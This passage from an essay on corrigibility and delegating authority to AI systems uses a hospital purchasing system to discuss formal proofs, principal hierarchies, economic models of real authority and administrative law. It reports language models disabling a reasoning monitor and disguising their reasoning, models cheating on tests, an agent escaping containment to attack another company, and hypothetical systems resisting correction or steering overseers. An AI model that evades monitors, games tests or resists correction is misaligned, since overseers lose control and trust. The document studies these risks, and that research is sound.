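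Hudson also mentions a smaller gap. The transformed goal discourages the system from blocking an update only if it has to give something up to do so. If the purchasing system could close the board's channel while placing an order, without giving anything up, its reward would be the same whether or not it closed the channel.

### How the transformation performed

Hudson first tested the basic version in a small simulated grid. To reach its goal, an agent had to cross two tiles, each of which shut it down 90% of the time. One tile stood for a designated channel and the other for an undesignated one, and the agent could disable each tile by pressing a button. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile but accept shutdown from the designated one.

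Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. When the designated channel was working, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one layout and 92% in another, about as often as a 90% signal allows. None of the four alternatives reached 10%. One of these could not refuse shutdown. When the other tile was already off, it pushed the button that disabled the designated channel in about 80% of runs, so removing its ability to refuse had given it a reason to block the request.

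In a second grid, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking certain unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. In an environment with plenty of fruit, the transformed agent accepted about 98% of updates, compared with 5% for an ordinary agent. A large bonus for accepting updates worked nearly as well, but the agent often ignored nearby ripe fruit to look for an update.

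Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they also learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When Hudson's prompt gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and the rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

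The transformation made the models accept being caught, but they still cheated in about 92% of cases. The models were also following a prompt, which is weaker evidence than a trained disposition, as Hudson acknowledges in suggesting tests that apply the method during training. None of the three experiments involved an agent that creates other agents, so only the proof supports the recursive version.

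### Nayebi's five ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single goal with five values ranked by priority. He first proves that no single reward stream can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to rewire its own rewards, and disasters that are wrongly rewarded.

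In Nayebi's model, an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its values are:

1. *Deference.* It gets +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Access to the switch.* It loses points for changing the chance that a shutdown command will work.
3. *Truthfulness.* It gets +1 if all its messages are true and −1 if any is false.
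4. *Low impact.* It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved. This discourages irreversible actions.
5. *Usefulness.* It gets points for its ordinary task, up to a fixed maximum.

The assistant adds these up with weights that keep a lower-ranked value from outweighing a higher-ranked one. For example, the weights could be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with task points between −1 and +1. An assistant that waits for approval then scores at least 10 + 0 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. One that acts without approval scores at most −10 + 0 + 6 + 0 + 1 = −3, so waiting always scores higher, however useful the action would be.

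Nayebi proves that with suitable weights the best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, send only true messages with the least impact, and then do the task as well as possible. If the purchasing system worked this way, it would not order saline without approval, even when it was certain the wards needed it.

He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An assistant can wait for approval every time and still do harm if the person approves everything without checking. The five values guarantee an expected benefit of at least zero only if the person refuses whenever refusing is better and shutdown itself is not harmful.

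### Assistants that create assistants

Nayebi extends the model to cover successors by allowing many rounds and adding a "spawn" action that starts a new agent. An assistant is corrigible over many rounds only if every agent it spawns obeys shutdown commands, leaves the switch alone and creates only agents that do the same. To meet this condition, Nayebi defines the spawn action so that each new agent inherits the five values. The theorem assumes this inheritance, so the hospital would have to enforce it, for example by letting the purchasing system start helpers only through a program that copies the values into them.

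Under that assumption, the assistant never fails if it has exactly the right values and plans perfectly. If it learned the values imperfectly, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the chance that it ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes a high-impact step:

chance of failure ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in the values and the planning, C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow, and T is the number of rounds. The discount factor γ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. At γ = 0.3, the sum in brackets is about 73,000 after ten rounds, so the errors must be tiny for the limit to be useful.

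Another difficulty is that choosing larger weights can satisfy the theorem's conditions only if the discount factor, γ, is below one third. A purchasing system with a γ that low would count a reward from its next round of orders less than a third as much as the same reward from the present round. When γ is higher, Nayebi relies on capping the rewards.

The theorem also includes a "control meter" that runs from 0, where people have full control, to 1, where they have none. If the assistant never commits one of the failures above, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For ten rounds and a level of 0.9, this bound is about 96%, which rules out very little, and it gets weaker with more rounds.

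In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi adds a penalty for an assistant that changes its own values or weights, or gets a person to change them. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so a correction that the board makes on its own should not count against the assistant. Nayebi describes the results as a guide to what developers should measure, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

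### Checking a system after an attack

Inherited values protect the hospital only as long as nobody overwrites them. Nayebi therefore asks whether an inspector could take any system after an attack, together with its environment, and determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility. He proves that no program can do this in every case, by the same route as Harrison and colleagues' result about access rights:

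1. Suppose that a checking program always gives the right answer.
2. Take any computer program P, and build an agent that runs P and does nothing else while P is running.
3. If P halts, the agent violates corrigibility, for instance by disabling its off switch.
4. The agent is therefore safe if and only if P never halts.
5. The checking program could then determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

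As with access rights, the hospital may still be able to prove that one carefully designed system is safe, but an attacker has no reason to leave behind a system that is easy to analyse.

Nayebi identifies a limited case that a program can check, in which the inspector repeatedly simulates the system for a fixed number of steps and looks for violations. Nayebi proves that the time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the system and that the inspector can add noise to protect private data. The company that made the system would not have to reveal its weights.

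The hospital could use such a test before reconnecting its purchasing system, but a system that behaved for a thousand steps could disable its switch on the next one. The test could also miss rare violations. In Nayebi's proof, the inspector scores each run as 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, then passes the system if the noisy average is below one quarter. A system that misbehaved in one run out of a thousand would very probably pass, although his definition of safety allows no chance of a violation.

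### Corrigibility as the only goal

Hudson and Nayebi both combine corrigibility with an ordinary task. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose removing the ordinary task from the system's goals, leaving only the goal of giving its principal the power to understand, guide and correct it. The system would still buy gloves, but only because the hospital asked it to, and following instructions is part of staying under the hospital's control.

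This would ease the tension between the fourth and fifth conditions. Under Potham and Harms's proposal, the purchasing system would have no separate goal of saving money that could give it a reason to build an uncorrectable helper. Building one would count as a failure because it would leave the board with less power.

Potham and Harms give two examples of how narrow the goal is. If a principal orders the system to throw away all the food in a pantry and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank, they count the donation as a violation because the system is pursuing something other than the principal's control. If the system finds a refrigerator door open, it may close it, since spoilage is hard to undo, but it should report what it did in case the principal left the door open on purpose.

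Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility might strengthen itself. A roughly corrigible system would help its principal find and fix its remaining faults, including any that make it less corrigible. With most other goals, a system whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to preserve the error. Potham and Harms call this a hypothesis and offer a research plan but no results. They propose to train models of different sizes and test whether the models accept new orders that conflict with old ones. They leave the question of whether corrigibility survives self-modification for later.

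### Ranking the people in charge

In these models, one party has the final say, but a working system takes instructions from several. AI companies publish principal hierarchies to settle which instructions prevail. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on the model), and then to users. OpenAI's Model Spec places OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

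If a hospital built its purchasing system on one of these models, its board would have the role of an operator or developer, and the model's maker would rank above it. The board could have the final say over the charter's four rules while the maker kept the final say over the model that applies them.

Helpers add another level below the purchasing system, which appoints them, gives them daily instructions and so acts as one of their principals. But its authority over them comes from the hospital, and corrigibility requires the helpers to rank the board above it. If the system told a helper to ignore the board's order to stop, the helper should stop anyway. A helper that obeyed only the system that appointed it would violate the fourth condition, even if it never disobeyed anyone whose authority it recognised. A helper's reports give the purchasing system information, not instructions.

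### An approval that arrives second-hand

Suppose the hospital's glove buyer, a helper with a limit of 5,000 dollars a month, gets a message from the ward buyer saying the board has agreed to a purchase of 20,000 dollars. The ward buyer has no power to approve such a purchase, so its message is at most evidence that the board has approved it.

Both formal constructions support this reading. In Nayebi's model, an approval is the person's own reply to the assistant's request, so the glove buyer would still be waiting. Hudson's agents accept goal changes only through designated channels, and a hospital could apply the same rule to approvals. The report of the board's decision might be honest but wrong, because the ward buyer may have misread the minutes or an attacker may have sent it a forged email.

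The glove buyer should therefore look for the decision in the board's records and check the amount, the supplier and the date. If it finds a matching entry, it can make the purchase. If it doesn't, it can spend what remains of its 5,000 dollars and ask the purchasing manager about the rest. A second message from the surgery buyer would add little if the surgery buyer had also heard the news from the ward buyer.

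The board could instead appoint the ward buyer as its messenger. The buyer's messages would then count as the board's, but anyone who took control of the buyer could speak for the board. This would undo attenuation in practice, because a helper with a small budget could release a large budget by reporting that someone else had agreed.

If the glove buyer receives a relayed order to stop, it could pause first and check afterwards, because an hour's delay in buying gloves usually does little harm. For saline, a false order to stop could be as dangerous as a false approval. But relying strictly on designated channels could also block a legitimate order to stop. In Hudson's first experiment, the agent was supposed to disable the shutdown signal that came through the undesignated channel. A nurse who noticed a dangerous order and told the nearest helper to cancel it might be using such a channel.

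### Limits that the system could overcome

Some critics doubt that a very capable system would keep accepting limits it could easily overcome. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern are roughly similar in intellect. He tests a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited area against six requirements, including accountability and corrigibility, and finds that it fails four. He leaves open whether a system capable of resisting correction can be corrigible.

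One of his requirements draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere in one's life. A kind master still has that power over a slave. By this standard, a board would not be free merely because its purchasing system happened to obey it.

Corrigibility theorists can reply that the objection assumes a system that wants to resist but holds back. Soares and colleagues aim for one that never has a reason to resist and so uses its capability to help the people correcting it. Hudson's test of language models is a small example. With the transformed goal, the models could disable the monitor but almost never did. However, they were far from superintelligent and were following a prompt.

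The reply is also incomplete, because people must still know when to use their control. Rost argues that the usual checks on power start to fail together when the governed can't understand those who govern, since all the checks rely on the same ability to oversee. If the hospital's board could no longer follow the system's reports, it could not judge the purchases, notice a deception or tell when to press the button. Even if the system were perfectly corrigible and obeyed every order, the board would not know what to order. The board could keep the system's work simple enough to follow, but that would make the system less useful.

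### Principals who disagree or have no right to command

A principal hierarchy settles disputes between ranks but not within a rank. If half the hospital's board orders the system to stop and the other half orders it to continue, the system can't resolve the conflict by obeying the board. The hospital needs a voting rule, and the system must be able to tell a decision of the board from the wishes of one outspoken member. Potham and Harms list systems with several principals among the problems for later research.

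Illegitimate principals are a greater danger, because corrigibility makes a system as useful to a thief as to its owner. Hudson warns that people could use the method to redirect an AI from a goal that benefits society to private interests. If a fraudster took over the board's account, a corrigible purchasing system would accept the fraudster's updates because they would come through the designated channel.

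Even legitimate principals can give terrible orders. Potham and Harms give an example in which a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the system refuses and offers accurate history instead. They classify the refusal as a failure of corrigibility. They also recommend technical limits that would prevent certain harmful actions whatever the principal ordered, along with certification for principals, audits and legal liability. The technical limits would have to come from outside the system's only goal, and someone other than the principal would have to set them.

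Defenders can answer that every powerful tool has this problem, and that societies know more about restraining people than about correcting an AI that resists. The hospital can require two signatures for an update, give different people control of money and code, and let a court settle who sits on the board. Hudson recommends rules about who may send updates and what those updates may contain. These measures protect against orders from the wrong person, but each also limits what legitimate overseers can correct in an emergency.

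### Whether an agent can give up its own judgment

One philosophical objection is that a sovereign agent can obey people for as long as it sees reason to, but cannot permanently hand over its judgment about whether to obey. If the agent is sovereign, the decision to defer is its own, so it can reconsider that decision later. Hart's parliament with continuing power is in the same position.

Corrigibility theorists can accept the argument and deny that it applies to the agent they want to build. That agent would never have been sovereign, so it would not have to give up sovereignty. Deference would be part of the goal by which it judges everything else, and that goal would give it no reason to abandon deference. The objection still matters for a system that already has other goals, such as one that has run for years under the solo charter. Such a system would judge a proposal to become corrigible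 by its present goals, and might well reject it.

The people in charge face the same question of whether they can give away their authority for good. Hudson's definition of corrigibility covers updates to any goal at any time, which seems to include a goal that resists all further updates. In Hart's terms, the board's power over the system is self-embracing, because the board can use it once to give it away permanently. Potham and Harms would let their system protect only its corrigibility to its principal, but a system that protects anything against its principal's orders is not completely corrigible. If the board ordered the purchasing system to stop taking orders, a system that followed Hudson's definition could warn the board that the change was permanent but could not refuse.

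## The view that delegation leaves the controller in charge only on paper

A corrigible purchasing system would carry out any order from the hospital's board, but the board might rarely know enough to give one. Some economists and AI researchers argue that whoever understands the decisions ends up making them, even when the rules give that authority to someone else. This can happen without the system overspending, disobeying anyone or changing its charter.

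The argument mainly concerns the board charter. Under the solo charter, the hospital has given up its say over amendments even on paper.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over its directors, but the directors may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

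In their model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some projects would be very bad, so neither party would pick one blindly. Each party investigates and learns either everything or nothing. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite. She has the right to overrule him, but she approves his choice because it benefits her on average and a blind choice could be disastrous.

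Before the cost of investigating, the principal can expect to gain:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Here B is what her favourite project is worth to her, E is the chance that she is informed, and e is the chance that the agent is. α is the average share of B that she gets from the agent's favourite project.

Suppose the best purchasing plan is worth 100 points to the board. The board has a 10% chance of being informed, the system has an 80% chance, and α is 0.6. The board then makes its own choice 10% of the time, and the system's choice goes through 72% of the time. In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The board expects 10 + 43.2 = 53.2 points.

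If the board gave the system the right to decide, and both were as likely to be informed as before, the board would expect 50 points. The board's formal authority is therefore worth only 3.2 points. It changes the result only when both parties are informed and disagree.

A better agent gives the principal less reason to investigate. The value to her of becoming informed is (1 − αe)·B, which is 52 points in this example. If the system improves until e is 95% and α is 0.9, that value falls to 14.5 points. The board would then sensibly check less, so it would be slower to notice if the system got worse.

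The agent may also prefer an uninformed principal. In the model, he gains from making her investigation easier only if the share of his benefit that he would keep under her favourite project is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. An agent who is usually informed and wants something quite different from her therefore does better not to help her investigate.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about human employees, who care about their careers and perks. The purchasing system may care about neither, but the argument applies whenever it ranks plans differently from the board. If the two always agreed, α would be 1 and the board would lose nothing by approving every plan. Corrigibility theorists could therefore accept the model and try to raise α, but the board cannot tell how high α is without investigating some plans itself.

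### How much a board can catch

The volume of work can take away real authority even from a competent board. Suppose that the purchasing system and its helpers send the board 1,000 proposals a day. The board reads 50, chosen at random, and catches 80% of the bad ones it reads. The share of all bad proposals that it stops is:

50/1,000 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%

If a board reads a random 50 of the 1,000 proposals it receives each day and catches 80% of the bad ones it reads, it stops 4% of all bad proposals. The other 96% take effect with its formal approval. Better judgment would hardly help, because even if the board caught every bad proposal it read, it would stop only 5%. To stop half of them with its present skill, it would have to read 625 proposals a day.

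Reading proposals at random works better against a repeated fault than against a single one. If one error in the code causes 100 bad proposals in a day, the board has about a 99% chance of catching at least one, provided it judges each separately. It can then order a repair to prevent further ones. But a single disastrous order has a 96% chance of getting through.

The board could also choose what to read. If an independent risk check placed 40 of those 100 bad proposals among the 50 the board reads, the board would stop 32% of the 100. If the purchasing system chose the 50, it would control what the board learned.

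Urgency makes the problem worse. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates for less time when a project will soon be out of date, and so is more likely to approve it unchecked. A system that sent its orders an hour before the supplier's deadline would get less scrutiny than one that sent them a week ahead.

### Authority on loan

Some economists think a boss's formal authority is harder to lose than this suggests. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that decision rights inside a firm always stay with the boss, because she can overturn any subordinate's decision. She can delegate only informally, through a promise that she keeps because breaking it would leave her worse off in the long run.

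Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager promises to accept a buyer's choice of suppliers. One month the buyer's choice costs 2,000 dollars more than the manager's would have. If she overrules him, the hospital saves 2,000 dollars, but he stops looking for bargains that save it 500 dollars a month. After four months the hospital has lost as much as it saved, so she has good reason to keep her promise.

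Aghion and Tirole give a similar reason for restraint. In their model, the best-run firm gives the boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference.

Neither reason seems to apply to software. The purchasing system would presumably keep searching for bargains after a veto, so the board could take back authority without making it search less. The more likely obstacle is the hospital's dependence on the system. Once it has dismissed its human buyers, the hospital can still reject a single order, but it can't easily take over purchasing again.

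Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, therefore holds that delegation is legitimate only if people keep their practical skills. The other four conditions are authorization, limited scope, oversight that people can follow, and the ability to contest decisions. Mateescu worries that, because people learn to supervise a task partly by doing it, repeated delegation may wear away the skill they need to judge the delegate. The hospital could have its staff place the orders themselves one week each quarter. This would cost some money, but the board would find out whether the hospital could still manage without the system.

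### An overseer who approves every rule

The controller can also lose control of the rules themselves. Suppose the purchasing system proposes ten amendments a month and the board approves every one unchanged. After three years, the board has adopted 360 amendments, each after a written proposal, a thirty-day wait and a vote. The board is still sovereign on paper, but the system has written most of the rules now in force.

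A board that approves every proposal may still be in control. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates often hold back proposals they expect the boss to reject, so the number of vetoes understates her influence. They suggest also looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom people try to please. If salespeople stop visiting the purchasing manager and start writing their catalogues to appeal to the system, real authority has probably moved to the system. The board could also test itself by having its secretary include a few deliberately bad amendments among those it reviews, then counting how many it rejects.

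*The Autonomous Governor*, an essay on rules for autonomous systems, describes how people could lose their role in a system because it succeeds. Whenever the system meets a new kind of conflict, a person resolves it and adds the decision to the rules. The system then handles similar conflicts alone, until no conflicts reach a person. People approved every rule and may still change any of them, but they never do. The essay suggests that authority nobody exercises may be no different from no authority.

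Whether an unused veto gives the controller real authority depends on why nobody uses it. A veto can influence every proposal if the proposer expects it to be used. But no British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and governments no longer draft bills with a royal veto in mind. The controller's veto matters only if the controller would recognize a proposal that should be rejected.

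The essay argues that further delegation or supervision probably would not solve the problem. A system allowed to propose amendments is still a delegate whose authority comes from people. A second AI system could check the first, but then something would have to check the second, and so on until the last checker was either a person or a program simple enough to verify. The essay also describes relying on corrigibility as risky, because a system that judges complex questions about its own authority might develop preferences about the answers, though it notes that nobody yet knows whether this would happen.

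### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever seized power.

People now influence these institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because institutions need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output and workers receive about 60% of that output, so companies need people as both customers and staff. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, though people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

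Their argument has four main steps:

1. Companies and governments that rely on AI outcompete those that insist on using people.
2. As AI replaces human work, people earn less and pay less tax, so companies and governments depend on them less.
3. People's explicit influence then weakens too. They still vote, but their representatives ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that protect workers.

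People might stay rich and lose only their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. Either could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A hospital's purchasing system, a supplier's sales agent and an insurer's pricing agent could all obey their owners and still together determine what treatment patients receive, without anyone having chosen it.

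Other institutions might not correct the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This protects people from poverty, but they now depend for money on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Societies that already have strong institutions when they adopt AI might do equally well. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices, police and army, and that AI could end this need too.

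*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh. It notes that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled before AI could replace most officials and engineers, institutions would still need people, and the second step would fail.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop this process even if they noticed it, because anyone who holds back will lose to competitors who don't, and because weaker human influence over politics and culture will make it harder to coordinate. This is plausible but untested. They propose measuring the process, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Their case is a forecast based on historical comparisons and economic reasoning, and they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete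 plan for preventing the outcome.

### When a delegate may delegate

Lawyers have never expected people in charge to do everything themselves, and courts have developed conditions under which someone can delegate work and still count as being in charge.

The oldest rule is the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". Whoever grants a power has presumably chosen a particular person to use it. The fox-hunters in the Jackson case relied on a related idea. Modern courts treat the maxim as a presumption that the original grant can override.

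In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a legal scheme gave local boards the power to discipline dockworkers. The London board let its port manager suspend some of them. The English Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect because nothing in the scheme allowed the board to delegate this power.

The test is whether the original grant permits further delegation. A grant to an AI system can easily meet this test, which depends on the grant's wording and not on the delegate's qualities. The hospital's Rule 2 lets the purchasing system appoint helpers but has no provision for those helpers to appoint their own, so under the maxim a helper could not appoint anyone.

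### The Carltona principle

British ministers can act through their officials despite the maxim. During the Second World War, officials took over a factory belonging to Carltona, a food company. The company objected that the commissioners who legally held this power had never considered the matter themselves. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many duties to perform them all personally, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for the decision and for choosing a suitable official.

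The principle has limits. In 1973, the British government detained the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial, and courts later convicted him of trying to escape. The UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions in 2020 because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the detention order, as the law required.

The Carltona test is whether the decision-maker works under a minister who answers for the decision, and whether the law allows someone other than the minister to make it. An AI system might fail this test because it is not an official. It is also unclear whether a computer's output counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the judges in an Australian court held that a computer-generated tax letter did not record a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

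Legislation can remove the doubt. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The hospital could similarly make a member of staff responsible for everything the purchasing system orders.

Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision counts as the minister's even if the minister has never heard of the case. This implies that ministers often lack real authority. The principle relies on Parliament to hold the minister to account, which works only if he would lose something by choosing officials badly.

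### Who answers for a subagent

Private law has a similar rule. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, agents are responsible for their subagents. But an employee who hires another employee is not automatically responsible for that person's mistakes. If the purchasing manager hires a clerk for the hospital, for example, the clerk becomes the hospital's own agent.

The purchasing system can have permission to appoint helpers, but it cannot be held responsible for them, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so responsibility would pass up the chain to the first person or organization. If an outside company ran the purchasing system as the hospital's agent, the company would be responsible to the hospital for the system and all its helpers. If the hospital ran the system itself, the hospital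 would be responsible to its suppliers and patients.

Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that a company cannot escape liability by claiming that its agent was unpredictable. Liability generally depends on whether the company could foresee that kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

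It is unsettled whether the owner of an agent that directs many others should be liable even without fault (strict liability). Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove who was careless in a long chain of agents. But Blycha and colleagues warn that it could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they can trace, limit and insure the risk.

Holding someone accountable after an act does not always deter the act. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that human operators know they could lose their careers if they misuse their authority, whereas an AI system has no career to lose. Suppose a human buyer places one bad order a day and the board catches 4% of bad orders. Over thirty days, the buyer has a 71% chance of being caught at least once, which might well deter him. The same odds would not deter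 the purchasing system, though each bad order caught would give the board a chance to repair the system.

DeBardeleben warns that an AI system built to fear penalties might resist shutdown or hide its faults to protect itself. He argues that organizations should instead respond to their own liability by taking precautions before an agent acts, such as limiting its access and reviewing important changes.

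An incident at OpenAI shows why he focuses on the organization. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Nobody directed them individually, but OpenAI had told the agent to attempt advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. Blaming only the agent would overlook these choices.

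Company law also addresses boards that cannot check everything. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies a duty from Delaware law to AI systems that improve themselves. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. This duty would require the hospital's board to make sure that it heard about the dangerous proposals, but not to read all 1,000 a day.

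The standard is easier for directors to meet than it may sound, because shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. No court has yet held that the safety of self-improving AI falls under the strictest version of the duty. Shareholders would have the strongest case against directors who knew that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, perhaps because it erased records of its own changes, and approved it anyway.

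### An agency that relied on a private company

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered how far a public body may rely on a private one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services for groups such as rural residents and schools. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the FCC sets their payments each quarter using a private non-profit company's estimate of how much the fund will need.

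Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given too much power to the FCC, which had then passed some of it to the private company. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It found that Congress had given the FCC adequate guidance and that the private company only advised the FCC, which kept the power to decide.

An AI system could pass the second test by drafting proposals for somebody else to approve. But the test mostly concerns formal authority. Under the FCC's rules, the company's estimates count as approved if the FCC does nothing for fourteen days, and the challengers complained that the FCC was a rubber stamp. Suppose the hospital amended Rule 4 so that a proposal took effect unless the board objected within thirty days. The board would still have the right to decide, but the system could change the charter whenever the board was too busy to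 read a proposal.

### Checking how a decision was made

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests using administrative law as a model for delegating AI governance to AI systems. Legislators and judges already supervise agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims. Constitutional rules about agencies would not bind a private hospital, but the hospital could borrow their methods.

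One lesson is to delegate for a limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit about very important questions. For the purchasing system, "Keep the wards supplied from vetted suppliers at the lowest price" might be clear enough, but "Improve purchasing" would not be. Caputo also notes that the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them power, because it decided that this left them too much freedom. By the same logic, the purchasing system should not decide which amendments are "technical".

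Judges can also check an agency's procedure when they cannot evaluate its conclusion. In what lawyers call "hard look" review, they ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons. The reasons must be the ones the agency acted on, not justifications it invented later. A language model can write plausible reasons for almost anything, so the hospital would need evidence that the stated reasons produced the decision. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings or its written reasoning could provide better evidence than courts get from human agencies, but he calls his analysis preliminary.

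Public participation may help more directly. American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and consider comments from the people affected. If the purchasing system had to do the same, a nurse could tell the board that a cheaper brand of gloves tears easily. The board would then have information that did not come from the system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises E, the chance that the principal (here, the board) is informed, and so returns some real authority to the board.

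Caputo would, for example, let AI systems research and draft the thresholds at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, while an accountable person might still accept or reject them. That person would face the same problem as the hospital's board. The arrangement would work for a few important thresholds a year, but probably not for 1,000 proposals a day.

### Dividing the final say

Giving one controller more real authority is also dangerous. James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, argued in 1788 that putting all the powers of government in the same hands was the very definition of tyranny. Obedient AI could increase this danger. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. A ruler with perfectly corrigible machines would not need their consent.

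Dividing authority also helps catch mistakes. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. At the hospital, the system could propose a purchase, the finance office could approve it, and an outside auditor could review it later. If two reviewers each catch 80% of bad orders and make mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. If both rely on the purchasing system's summary, they may miss the same 20%.

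But several controllers may each supervise less than a single one would. Suppose a check costs 3,000 dollars in staff time and saves the hospital 8,000 dollars. A single owner would pay for it. If four departments share the savings equally, each gains only 2,000 dollars, so no department has a reason to pay for the check alone. Aghion and Tirole show that sharing the returns in this way can reduce supervision and increase the agent's real authority. They add that an agent may be able to play its principals off against each other. The purchasing system might get a contract past the finance office by citing the doctors' approval, and past the doctors by citing the finance office's.

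Divided authority can also make it hard to tell who is to blame, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands". If the wards run out of saline, the finance office can say it trusted the system's forecast, the auditor can say it saw only a sample, and the system's maker can say the hospital chose the goal.

Parties that divide authority can still be jointly responsible for how it is used. Under joint and several liability, an injured person may recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then settle their shares among themselves. British cabinet ministers must publicly defend the government's decisions or resign, even if they argued against them in private. The hospital could likewise be accountable to patients as a single body while dividing the power to decide among its board, finance office and auditor.

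Joint liability ensures that somebody pays for harm, but it doesn't ensure that anybody can prevent it in time, so the hospital would still need a rule for disagreements. It could let any of the three bodies halt a purchase but require all three to agree before raising the system's limit. For essential supplies such as saline, where a halt could harm patients, it might require two of them to agree to a halt.

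## Can the delegator know what it has created?

Suppose the hospital's purchasing system has rewritten itself, and the board must decide whether to let the new version keep buying. The board wants to know whether the new version still prefers vetted suppliers and would still stop on command. These are dispositions, or how a system tends to act, including in situations that may not have arisen yet. The proof view requires assurance about them because its agents approve a successor only after establishing what it will do. The view that every successor must accept correction also requires this assurance. Hudson's penalty works only if somebody can tell which helpers would resist updates, and Nayebi's theorem assumes that each new agent has inherited the five values.

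Those who rely on a fixed limit claim to need assurance only about a successor's effects. Zhu and Wang, for example, say their results cover effects that pass through their ledger's checks, not whether two versions of a program behave alike. The payment program can refuse an order for 200,000 dollars without information about why the system placed it. But a monitor can't compare an action with the limit without information about what the action will do, so this approach still requires accurate descriptions of a successor's tools.

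### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argued that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, and built a system that tests its rewrites instead. It starts with one programming agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

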